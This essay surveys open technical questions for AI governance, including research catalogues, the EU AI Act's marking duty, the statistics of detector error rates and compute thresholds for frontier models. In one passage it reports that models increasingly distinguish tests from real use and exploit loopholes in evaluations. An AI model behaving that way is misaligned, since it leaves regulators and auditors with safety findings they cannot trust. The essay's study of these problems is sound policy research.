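# Open Technical Questions for AI Policy: How They Are Found, Catalogued, Ranked and Used

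## What these catalogues are and why they exist

Governments often write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) whose success depends on technical knowledge nobody has yet. Since the late 2010s, researchers have published lists of these open questions, which they use to steer research and advise policymakers.

In October 2022, for example, the United States introduced export controls that restricted the sale to China of a broad range of high-end computer chips, the kind that developers need in large numbers to build advanced AI. Officials had to define the restricted chips by their technical specifications. Nvidia's A800 chip complied with the rule but could still perform complex AI tasks, and it was a top seller in China until the United States updated the controls in October 2023. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) cites the A800 as evidence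 that the specifications arguably left a loophole.

Better drafting alone would not have closed it, because someone first has to find out which measurable properties of a chip (its speed, its memory, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips) make it good for AI work, and how those differ from the properties that matter to a physics laboratory or a gamer. Reuel and colleagues include that question among the 101 numbered examples in their paper. They call the field technical AI governance and define it as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". "Technical" covers mathematics, engineering and the physical sciences, and "governance" means the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI.

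A catalogue is a published, organised list of unanswered questions of this sort. It usually groups them into problem areas, each a family of related questions. A research question is specific enough that a study could answer it. For example, Reuel and colleagues call one problem area classification of workloads, which concerns identifying what kind of job a data centre is running while respecting the customer's privacy. One research question within it is whether an observer can reliably sort jobs into training an AI model, running a finished one, and work unrelated to AI, perhaps from the pattern of processor use. An engineer could test this by running a few thousand known jobs and counting the errors. The list also includes "How do potential risks differ across domains?", which no single study could answer and which is really a problem area phrased as a question. Reuel and colleagues describe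 their catalogue as incomplete, and its questions are examples, so anyone who wants to fund or carry out the work should expect to make some questions more specific first.

### How developers make, test and release a model

Nearly all the questions concern some stage in the life of an AI model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, describes these stages. A modern model is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units arranged in layers. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The model's behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Developers first gather and clean a very large body of text, images or other data. In pre-training, the model processes this data while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce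 its mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model with smaller sets of examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding wanted outputs and penalising unwanted ones (reinforcement learning).

Compute is the hardware and processing used to train or run AI systems. Regulators and researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetical step. Pre-training uses the most compute. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Few organisations can afford that much compute, which is one reason regulators find it attractive to monitor. "Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Last year's frontier model may be ordinary today, so rules for frontier AI need a definition that can be updated.

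Before and after release, developers and outsiders run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do or tends to do. An evaluation may be a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with scores, or red-teaming, in which people search for ways to make the system misbehave. Evaluations are often mentioned together with audits, in which someone outside the team responsible examines a developer's systems or practices against stated criteria. An auditor may rely on evaluation results but may also ask who ran the tests, which version of the model was tested, and what the company did about a bad score.

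Developers release models in two main ways, and the difference matters a lot for policy. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let users send in requests, which allows it to watch for misuse, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. Outside testers then often have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot look inside the model. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. (Some open-weight models are also open source, a stricter label that usually covers training data and code as well.) Researchers and smaller firms benefit considerably from open weights, but nobody can recall published weights, and users can more easily remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored.

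### What technical work can do for policy

The think tank interface helped produce the catalogue. Its summary for policy readers, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, describes two shortages. Policymakers lack technical information, so they cannot easily tell where to intervene or which option would work. They also lack technical tools, so there may be no way to implement a policy even after everyone has agreed to it. Reuel and colleagues divide the remedy into three services, which they call identify, inform and enhance.

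Identifying means showing that a problem needs a government's attention. Their example is AI video generation. Someone who follows the technical advances closely can predict more accurately how serious the risk from faked videos of real people will become, and so whether a response is needed.

Informing policy means helping an official choose between options already under consideration. A government might require developers to register their models or to disclose certain facts, and it might check compliance in advance or settle disputes afterwards. Which option works better can depend on technical details. For example, another question in the catalogue is how efficiently developers can train a model across many small clusters of machines. If they can do so efficiently, a rule that covers only the largest data centres will miss some of the training it is meant to catch.

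Enhancing means adding an option or making an existing one enforceable. If researchers could build evaluations that gave trustworthy results with only black-box access, outside auditors could examine many more models than they do now, and a regulator could enforce safety requirements without first obtaining every company's weights. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a talk given a week before the paper appeared, Bucknall (2024) described the related but more modest job of filling in the details of policies that others have proposed.

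The same research can serve more than one of these purposes, but the purpose changes how good the result has to be. A rough method for sorting data-centre jobs might be enough to identify a trend in how customers use compute. A regulator enforcing a reporting duty would need a method that works even if customers disguise a job by splitting it across several accounts or providers, or by adding noise to the machines' activity. Reuel and colleagues list resistance to such gaming as a separate open problem.

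Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. A catalogue does not remove this dilemma, but it can shorten the wait somewhat by directing research towards the evidence that a pending decision needs.

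### Where the technical questions stop

Two neighbouring subjects are easy to confuse with this one. Alignment and safety research aims to make AI systems themselves behave better. Law, politics and ethics deal with what a society should want from AI and who should decide.

Reuel and colleagues exclude work whose direct aim is to make AI systems safer or more robust, though the distinction is sometimes fine. They leave out methods of hardening a model against adversarial attacks, which are inputs crafted to get round its safeguards. But they include methods of detecting such attacks as they happen, because a company can act on a detection and counts of attacks are useful evidence for policy. They also include models that resist malicious modification, which would ordinarily be called a safety technique. Their reason is that a developer who had such a model could publish its weights with less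 risk, which would give policymakers a wider range of release options to consider.

"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" takes no position on what society should want. Some of the tools it catalogues would work against each other, since giving outside researchers wide access to a model may conflict with keeping it secure. Others could be misused. Chip-based monitoring that lets a government detect large private training projects might also let it spy on individuals who use the same hardware legitimately. The paper warns against "techno-solutionism", the habit of treating a technical fix as an answer to a social problem, and says that solving every problem on its list would not solve AI governance.

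A single policy can raise all of these questions. Suppose a government requires a licence to release a frontier model, and a model must pass a safety evaluation to get one. Whether the evaluation can tell a dangerous model from a safe one is a question for technical AI governance, and the evidence so far is discouraging. Reuel and colleagues warn that, because current evaluations are fragile, such a regime might fail to ensure safe products and also create a false sense of security. More recently, Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test. How to build a model that deserves to pass is a question for safety research. Measurement cannot settle how much risk is acceptable in return for how much benefit, or whether a small laboratory that gives its weights away should carry the same burden as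 a company worth hundreds of billions.

Something close to this has already happened without a licensing law. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out through testing that their new models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, leaving the technical question open, and decided for themselves how much of the remaining risk the public should bear. A licensing authority would have had a better claim to make that decision, but it would have had the same inconclusive test results.

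### From a political agenda to technical lists

The early catalogues were mostly about politics. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, written at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a three-part agenda and compared each part to an aspect of building a new city: the "technical landscape" to the price and strength of steel, "AI politics" to the quarrels among developers, residents and businesses, and "ideal governance" to the master plan. He worried mainly about inequality, AI-assisted totalitarianism, war between great powers, and a race in which countries or firms neglect safety. He separated safety from governance more simply than later writers would. Safety covered how people build AI, and governance covered the institutions and contexts in which they build and use it. A technical tool that serves a regulator does not clearly belong to either. Dafoe does ask, though,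 how far outsiders could observe that an AI system is safe, as an inspector would need to. He also discusses verification, which means checking a claim without relying on the word of the person who makes it, but he places it under AI politics, beside standards and enforcement, as a possible way to avoid or end a race. The 2024 catalogue has a separate chapter on verification, made up of technical problems.

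In 2021 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the research group behind Dafoe's agenda, published a looser list, *Some AI Governance Research Ideas*. Anderljung and Carlier asked colleagues there for projects that a junior researcher could take on, some taking a few months and others long enough for a doctorate. They made no strong claims about the importance of any idea, and each represented only the view of the person who wrote it. Most were historical or political, such as the influence of American nuclear strategists in the early Cold War, nuclear safety in China, and past bubbles in AI investment. Four concerned compute, including China's access to cutting-edge chips and the role that companies renting out computing power might play in governance.

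When Reuel and colleagues began work on their own catalogue, they searched two databases of academic papers for titles and abstracts that combined "technical" with AI governance or regulation, and found nothing. Plenty of relevant research existed in cryptography, hardware security and machine learning, but few of the researchers would have called it governance. The preprint came out in July 2024 and a revised, peer-reviewed version in 2025. The catalogue sorts problems by what a governing body needs to do and which part of AI development it needs to act on. Reuel and colleagues share Dafoe's earlier worry about a race that sacrifices safety, and treat it as a reason to work on technical security mechanisms.

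Narrower lists have followed, such as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which cites the 2024 catalogue and covers only how to manage the risks of the most capable systems. The safety report by Bengio and colleagues is also partly a catalogue, since its sections set out gaps in the evidence to guide future research.

A fairly small group of people compiles these lists. Anderljung co-edited the 2021 list and is an author of the 2024 paper. Yoshua Bengio is also an author of that paper and chairs the safety report. Bucknall co-led the 2024 paper and is a chapter lead on the safety report, and Dafoe was one of the report's informal reviewers. The 2024 paper has more than thirty authors, from universities, think tanks and a few companies, and they acknowledge that experts defined its categories and that no ground truth exists to test them against. Agreement between two catalogues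 is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people may have written both.

The intended readers of these catalogues have changed more than the people who compile them. Dafoe addressed scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme risks. Reuel and colleagues write for technical researchers and their funders, and include a table of problems suited to the training of cryptographers, hardware engineers, statisticians and others. For policymakers, there is the summary from interface and a two-page brief in the paper's appendix. Both recommend that governments fund this research through open calls, and that public bodies such as AI safety institutes, which have so far concentrated on running evaluations, work on more of these questions themselves.

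## Finding out what policymakers need to know

Before funding research on a technical question, it is worth checking that an official could use the answer. People compiling a catalogue can read laws to work out which techniques the drafters took for granted, or look up the questions that governments publish. They can also bring officials and scientists together to propose and vote on questions, or interview and survey officials. These methods identify rather different needs, so the choice of method affects which questions are listed.

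### Reading laws for the techniques they assume

A statute that requires developers to keep bias out of their training data depends on someone being able to measure bias in billions of documents. A researcher can list the technique that each duty in a legal text needs and check whether published methods can provide it. Reuel did this with different co-authors in *Position Paper* (2024), which compares policy documents from the European Union (EU), the United States and China with the state of the art in handling data, compute, models and their output. The paper finds significant gaps, and its subtitle calls for technical research and technical talent.

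With this method, nobody has to guess whether an answer is needed, because a legislature has already passed a law and companies may face fines for breaking it. But the method misses the needs of officials who are still drafting rules, and of those who dropped an idea because they thought it unworkable. It also depends on reading the law correctly, and engineers sometimes misread it.

*Governance-as-Code* (2026) is a recent example. It derives seven technical gaps from Articles 8 to 15 of the EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, which set the requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring. One gap concerns reproducibility. The requirements implicitly assume that a system given the same input will produce the same output, so that an inspector can repeat a test. Systems built on large language models (the kind of model behind chatbots) often do not. Their output usually involves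 some randomness, and many also look up documents when a user asks a question, so the same question can draw on different material from one test to the next.

*Governance-as-Code* includes a gap only if it rests on a specific obligation, arises from a concrete property of generative systems, and could be addressed by an automated check in a developer's software. The third condition makes the list practical, but it excludes any problem that has no automated check, even one regulators care about a great deal. The paper does not claim to be exhaustive. It also corrects a framing error that it describes as common in technical treatments of the Act, including its own earlier version, and that concerns companies building on another firm's model. Such a company can check that the supplier's training-data summary exists and is machine-readable, then document the layers it controls itself, such as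 its fine-tuning data and the documents its system looks up. This is a much smaller technical problem than reconstructing the supplier's training data.

### Asking governments and officials

Some governments publish their own questions. In the United Kingdom, departments use documents called Areas of Research Interest to tell academics and funders what the departments want to know. In the United States, the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act) requires large federal agencies to write "learning agendas". These multi-year plans list policy-relevant questions and the data and methods the agency might use to answer them.

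These documents are the closest thing to a direct statement of what policymakers want to know, so a catalogue should take them into account. They have limits, though. A department will not publish a question that reveals a weakness it wants to hide. Multi-year plans also go out of date quickly, because the field changes every few months. And officials can only ask about what they have heard of. An official may want to know whether a foreign company is keeping to an agreement on AI training, but is unlikely to ask about patterns of processor use in a data centre.

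The conservation scientist William Sutherland and his colleagues developed a method that addresses part of this problem by bringing the two groups together. For *The identification of 100 ecological questions of high policy relevance in the UK* (2006), policy organisations and academic institutions consulted at least 654 people and collected 1,003 questions. Representatives then met for two days and cut the list to 100. Scientists took part in the discussion, but the preferences of the policy organisations decided which questions were kept. This matters because scientists who both propose the questions and vote on them can produce a list of their own interests, even when officials are named as participants.

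Sutherland and colleagues found that the policy representatives preferred general questions to narrow ones, because broad issues drive policy. But scientists are usually better at answering specific questions, so someone has to turn the general question into a researchable one, and that step can go wrong even after a careful vote. The method also gives more influence to whoever attends, and questions that everybody understands quickly tend to do better in a two-day meeting.

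Surveys reach people who would never attend a workshop. One established form is the Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see feedback between rounds. The usual aim is consensus, but a variant called the Policy Delphi is meant to bring out disagreements and the assumptions behind them. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) reports a Policy Delphi on European AI governance, run in mid-2024. Of the 203 experts invited, 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, with 12 answering both.

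Only five respondents in each round were policymakers, from the European Commission (the EU's executive) and the European Parliament. Two respondents came from industry in the first round and one in the second. The researchers wrote the questions after testing the themes at a roundtable in Brussels, so the panel mostly rated and ranked needs that others had proposed. Ranking worked poorly. Respondents said that many of the options seemed equally important, and the second round dropped the ranking questions. Respondents could explain their answers in text boxes, which helped, but a survey of this kind is better at showing which of the offered options people dislike than at finding needs that nobody thought to include.

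Interviews avoid some of this because the interviewer can ask what decision the official faces, when it is due, and what information would change it. But interviews are slow, and officials often speak only if nobody quotes them, which makes the results hard for others to check.

The evidence gaps identified in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) are another source. Independent scientists write the report, advised by a panel nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations. For example, the report finds that fraud and abuse involving AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Such a gap may or may not hold up a decision. A government can ban AI-generated images of child abuse without knowing how many exist, but it needs an estimate of how much AI-generated content is in circulation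 to judge how useful a detector will be.

### Working through one legal duty

Article 50(2) of the AI Act illustrates how a law can raise research questions. It requires providers, meaning the companies that develop an AI system and put it on the market, to mark any audio, images, video or text the system generates in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it as artificial. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only "as far as this is technically feasible". What a provider has to achieve also depends on the cost, the type of content and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

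The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that this extension comes from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Council of the EU adopted on 29 June. Another firm, Faegre Drinker, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, gives the details. The Commission says six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate on 8 and 9 July, Reed Smith reports. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. A company that doesn't sign has to show national regulators that its own measures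 are good enough, and the Commission warns that different authorities will assess these individually. Separate guidelines explain whom Article 50 covers. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, states that the guidelines apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages.

Under the code, providers generally have to mark images, audio, video, and text in formatted files such as PDFs in two ways. The first is metadata, information attached to the file, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. The second is a watermark, a pattern embedded in the content that people cannot perceive but software can detect. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text is exempt. Providers must also offer a free detector, with some exceptions for smaller providers facing heavy use.

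Each of the four adjectives leads to a different piece of research.

Under the code, marking is effective if people can access the detector's result and understand what it means. The code sets no numerical measure for this and suggests that companies may run panel studies. Researchers could measure what share of ordinary users can correctly say what a detector's result implies after seeing it. Negative results are probably the difficult case, because a detector that finds no mark has not shown that a person made the picture. The mark may be gone or may belong to another company's system. A psychologist could test different wordings of the result on a few hundred people without any new engineering.

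"Reliable" means the detector tells a provider's marked content apart from everything else when nobody has altered the content. The question is how often the detector misses marked content and how often it flags unmarked content, for items of different lengths, sizes and subjects. The code singles out text as difficult. Providers must watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but the code accepts that these marks may be less reliable than those in very long text. Providers may therefore restrict the text detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, until better methods appear.

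"Robust" refers to how those error rates change after someone alters the content. The code separates ordinary handling, such as compression, cropping, screenshots, translation and printing followed by scanning, from deliberate attacks. An attacker might remove a mark, or copy one onto a genuine photograph to make it appear artificial. Ordinary handling and attacks need separate experiments because an attacker, unlike an ordinary user who crops a picture, will keep trying until the detector fails.

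Recent evidence suggests that image watermarks resist deliberate removal poorly. In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner tested a single attack against several leading image watermarks. The attack required neither knowledge of the watermark nor access to its detector, yet even the most resistant watermark was detectable in only 43% of attacked images. The winning team in a competition held with the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference reported in 2025 that it had removed about 96% of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images. Both results come from specialists attacking schemes chosen for research, and they do not show how often ordinary users remove watermarks or how well every commercial watermark would hold up. But specialists' attacks still matter to a regulator concerned with fraud, because one specialist can turn an attack into a tool that others can use.

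The 2026 code is consistent with this evidence. It says that in most cases no single marking technique meets all four requirements, so it requires two layers. Using both helps because they fail in different ways. For example, a screenshot discards the metadata, but the watermark may survive. Forensic detection software looks for signs of AI generation in content that has lost its marks, but the code says this approach is too immature to meet the Act's requirements.

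"Interoperable" means, for example, that a newsroom with a video of unknown origin should not have to try fifty companies' detectors one after another. At the time of publication, relevant standards existed only for signed metadata, so signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt a solution for watermarks. They can let a common service route queries to the right detectors, add a public "signpost" to the content showing which detector to use, or set up a shared detector. The research question is whether any of these can find the right detector without making the watermark easier to attack, as a badly designed signpost might.

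The phrase "as far as this is technically feasible" means that this research can change what the existing law requires, as well as helping officials make decisions as an ordinary research agenda does. If someone invents a text watermark that survives paraphrasing at a reasonable cost, companies can no longer argue that nothing better exists, and the duty becomes stricter without a vote in parliament.

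### Why "reliable" needs a number

The code requires companies to demonstrate "low error rates" but does not specify how low. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 items, of which 500 (5%) are AI-made. It correctly flags 99% of these, or 495, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,500, or 95. About one in six of its 590 flags is therefore wrong, although most people would call a detector with these error rates very good.

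In general, if a share *p* of the items is AI-made, and the detector flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the rest, the proportion of flags that are correct is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The result depends heavily on *p*, the share of items that are AI-made, which is not a property of the detector. If only 1% of the items were AI-made, half of the same detector's flags would be wrong. If the share stayed at 5% but the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, about 98% of the flags would be right. Knowing a company's error rates is therefore not enough to judge how far to trust a flag, which is why the missing data on the prevalence of AI-generated content matter to a regulator.

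Each company's detector normally looks for that company's own mark, so a service might send every item to several detectors. If it uses ten, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, and they make their mistakes independently, nearly 10% of the items that no AI made will get at least one false flag. In the example above, that adds up to about 900 false alarms alongside the 495 correct flags, so only about a third of the flags are right. A signpost that sends each item to a single detector would avoid most of these false alarms. Anyone setting a number for "reliable" therefore first needs to know which route the industry will take to "interoperable".

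Developers can usually lower the false-alarm rate by requiring stronger evidence before the detector flags anything. The detector then misses more marked content, especially in short texts, which contain little evidence. A school deciding whether to accuse a pupil should want hardly any false alarms, whereas a fact-checker looking for items to examine by hand can tolerate many. Researchers can measure this trade-off, but no experiment can settle which error is worse, so someone with public authority has to decide how to balance them.

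At present, companies largely choose their own tests. The code allows them to rely on internal benchmarks, subject to review by regulators, until recognised methods emerge. Two companies could both report low error rates after testing on quite different samples, and a regulator would have trouble comparing them. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes the Commission's advice on technical methods as "very high level", which is understandable in rules meant to outlast particular techniques. That leaves researchers with the fairly urgent task of building a public benchmark with agreed samples, alterations and attacks, which the code encourages signatories to help create.

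### What other duties presuppose

Other legal duties adopted or in force in 2026 yield research questions in the same way. The last column of the table is an interpretation, because legislators rarely write down the abilities they are assuming.

| Duty or power | What it involves | Technical ability it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers mark AI-generated output so that others can detect it | Marks that survive editing, and detectors with known error rates |
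| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | Since August 2026 the Commission can enforce the rules on these models, including by evaluating a model and demanding access to it | Tests whose results can support a finding about serious risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 large developers must publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Monitoring that notices an incident, and a workable test of which events count |
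| California's auditor registry | The state keeps a register of AI auditors | A way to tell a competent audit from a poor one |

Some abilities in the table are harder to achieve than others. A company can detect the theft of its model's weights with fairly conventional security tools, but detecting that a model has behaved deceptively in a customer's office is much harder, and the 72-hour deadline is of little use if nobody notices. The EU's power to demand access is also of little use without a trustworthy test. Some duties apply only above a compute threshold, which makes sense only if training compute is a fair guide to risk.

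### Whether the demand is real

A sceptic could say that researchers list whatever questions interest them and then claim that policymakers need the answers. The people who write catalogues are mostly researchers, and a claim of policy relevance helps them get funding. Reuel and colleagues conclude that many of the problems they list require researchers to work with policymakers, industry and civil society.

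Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, make a similar complaint about tests of AI systems for diplomacy and defence. They screened 79,954 records, nearly all of them titles and abstracts of papers published between 2018 and April 2026, and found 12 papers that directly evaluated AI for foreign policy or used a close substitute. Five covered real-world matters, such as how language models and human experts differ in war games, and the other seven used strategy games such as *Diplomacy*. The proportion, about 0.015%, is of limited use because most papers on machine learning have no reason to mention foreign policy. A fairer comparison is with the 413 papers they found in a broader set, many on neighbouring subjects such as cyber operations and general negotiation.

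Pozniak and Sania also find that much of the broader work starts with a model and a way it might fail, then looks for a task that exposes the failure. They call this a "supply-side bias" and propose starting from the work that officials do. For example, if an official watches for signs that a conflict is about to escalate, researchers would first write a "task card" specifying the scenario, the available signals, how those signals might mislead, and when the system ought to be uncertain. The system would produce a risk assessment with links to its evidence. Researchers would then check whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, how many false alarms it raises, and whether it keeps the caveats in its sources. They would also compare officials working alone, the system working alone, and the two together, with an accountable person making the decision.

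This is a sensible way to write a research question, and it would improve many entries in the general catalogues. But Pozniak and Sania screened published papers and did not ask any officials, and the tasks they suggest are their own illustrations of what a foreign ministry does. They acknowledge that governments may already run classified evaluations, in which case the gap is smaller than it appears from public sources. They also observe that many early uses of AI in foreign policy appear administrative. If surveyed, desk officers might well rank translation and summarising cables above detecting escalation.

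There is little evidence about what officials say they want. Respondents to the survey by Ojanen and colleagues agreed most clearly that whether European AI rules last will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on their scope or technical details. Asked about risks to democratic societies, 55% of the first-round panel chose concentration of power, 46% disinformation and 41% algorithmic discrimination. These results are weak evidence of European officials' views, because 55% of the 22 respondents is only 12 people, and other experts outnumbered the policymakers by more than three to one.

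The emphasis on enforcement partly supports the technical catalogues, since a regulator cannot enforce a marking rule without a detector it trusts. But Ojanen and colleagues also stress the authorities' commitment and resources, which suggests a need that no catalogue can meet, since a better benchmark will not much help an agency with too few inspectors.

The sceptic's charge is therefore fair against some questions and weak against others. A compiler can tell which by asking which body would use the answer, for what decision, by when, and what it would do differently if the answer were no. The question about marking passes this check easily. National regulators have had to judge companies' detectors since August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so a good public benchmark published before mid-2028 could change what the code requires. A question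 that fails the check may still deserve an answer, since officials now rely on many techniques that they could not have asked for before someone invented them. But a catalogue should then present the question as a researcher's bet about what governments will need, not as something they have asked for.

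## Questions about which systems and chips a rule should cover

The marking duty in Article 50(2) applies to any provider whose system generates content. Heavier duties, such as assessing a model for catastrophic risks, would make little sense for a university group with a small model, so legislators have to specify which models they apply to. Companies need to know early whether a rule covers them, and the wording has to work for future models. The main laws on frontier AI rely on the amount of computation used in training.

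### Why laws count training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The provider of a model above this compute threshold must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. For many language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this approximation:

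training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and nearly all of them are weights. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU line. A model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens needs about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the line. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Other models use only some of their parameters for each token, so using their total parameter count in the formula would overstate their compute.

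Developers can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Under the Commission's assumptions for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, of which half is achieved), 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 8,000 chips running for a month. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $11 million. Many companies could afford this but university groups rarely could, which is why the threshold exempts most small developers.

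The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have slightly exceeded the threshold.

Compute also correlates with capability, because bigger models trained on more data generally perform better and the FLOP count reflects both model size and data. Counting parameters alone would work badly because it ignores the data. Among the small models in the Commission's annex, one with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, while one with only 600 million took 1.3 × 10²³ because its developer used about eleven times as many tokens. Compute is less closely linked to harm, because capability is itself an imperfect proxy for risk, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, and training compute is a step further removed from risk.

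Choosing the threshold also involves deciding whom to regulate. The Commission uses a second, lower threshold to indicate which models count as general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, gives this threshold as 10²² FLOP in the draft, and the final version has 10²³. The Commission explains that the figure rose because it removed from its sample models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

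### The European and American lines

The Digital Omnibus did not change the main EU threshold, which is still 10²⁵ in the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes a "frontier model" under that law as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The 405-billion-parameter model above would need about 41 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. The EU presumes that the model, as actually trained, poses systemic risk, but California does not treat it as a frontier model.

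Article 51 of the EU AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, so on a literal reading, a developer that managed to do much of its training with integer (whole-number) arithmetic would lower its European count. Switching to less precise floating-point arithmetic would not have this effect, because the Commission's guidelines tell providers to count all floating-point operations equally, whatever their precision.

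The two thresholds also have different consequences. In the EU, a provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue that it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, but the provider must supply the evidence and cannot rely on the model's safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In California, any company that trains a frontier model must report serious incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

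### What counts as training

The approximation describes a model learning from a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model also writes its own attempts at a task, which are then scored. The Commission's annex on compute does not mention reinforcement learning by name. It tells providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, except the compute spent training a separate reward model to do the scoring. It is less explicit about the compute used to write the attempts.

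Counting the compute used to generate training data can push a model over a regulatory threshold. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model generates 8 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them. The training adds about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a total of 9.7 × 10²⁴, just under the European threshold of 10²⁵. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per parameter per token, or another 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings the total to about 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

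The Commission's treatment of synthetic data, meaning data that an AI model generates, suggests including it. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data. A company could therefore lower its compute count by publishing its synthetic data, without making its model less capable.

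Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is a bigger gap. The small model acquires much of the larger one's ability, but under the annex, providers need not count the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model trains on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of which the 405-billion-parameter model generated. Training the small model takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and generating its synthetic data takes about 8.1 × 10²³. The total is about 15% of the European threshold and excludes the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the larger model.

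Lawyers have read the guidelines differently on this point. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a summary on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, says the original model's compute counts toward whether a distilled version is general-purpose. The annex appears to contradict this, but the guidelines also treat a provider's later development of its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle. That gives the blog's reading some support when one company makes both versions.

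The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company modifying another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so it rarely comes close. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify that model without becoming a provider, even though this exceeds the threshold for a new model.

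The technical question behind all these cases is how much capability each kind of compute adds. Researchers could train a series of small models with the same total compute, divided differently between pre-training, reinforcement learning and distilled data, and compare the results. If a FLOP of reinforcement learning improves some dangerous skill far more than a FLOP of pre-training, a rule that adds them together measures the wrong quantity.

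### Computation after release

A trained model often does better on a hard problem if it writes a long chain of reasoning first, or produces many answers and keeps the best. Both methods use more inference compute, the computation spent on running a model, but don't change the amount of compute used to train it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that none ties any obligation to inference.

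*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes measuring both, by taking a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute:

score = *a* log(training compute) + *b* log(inference compute)

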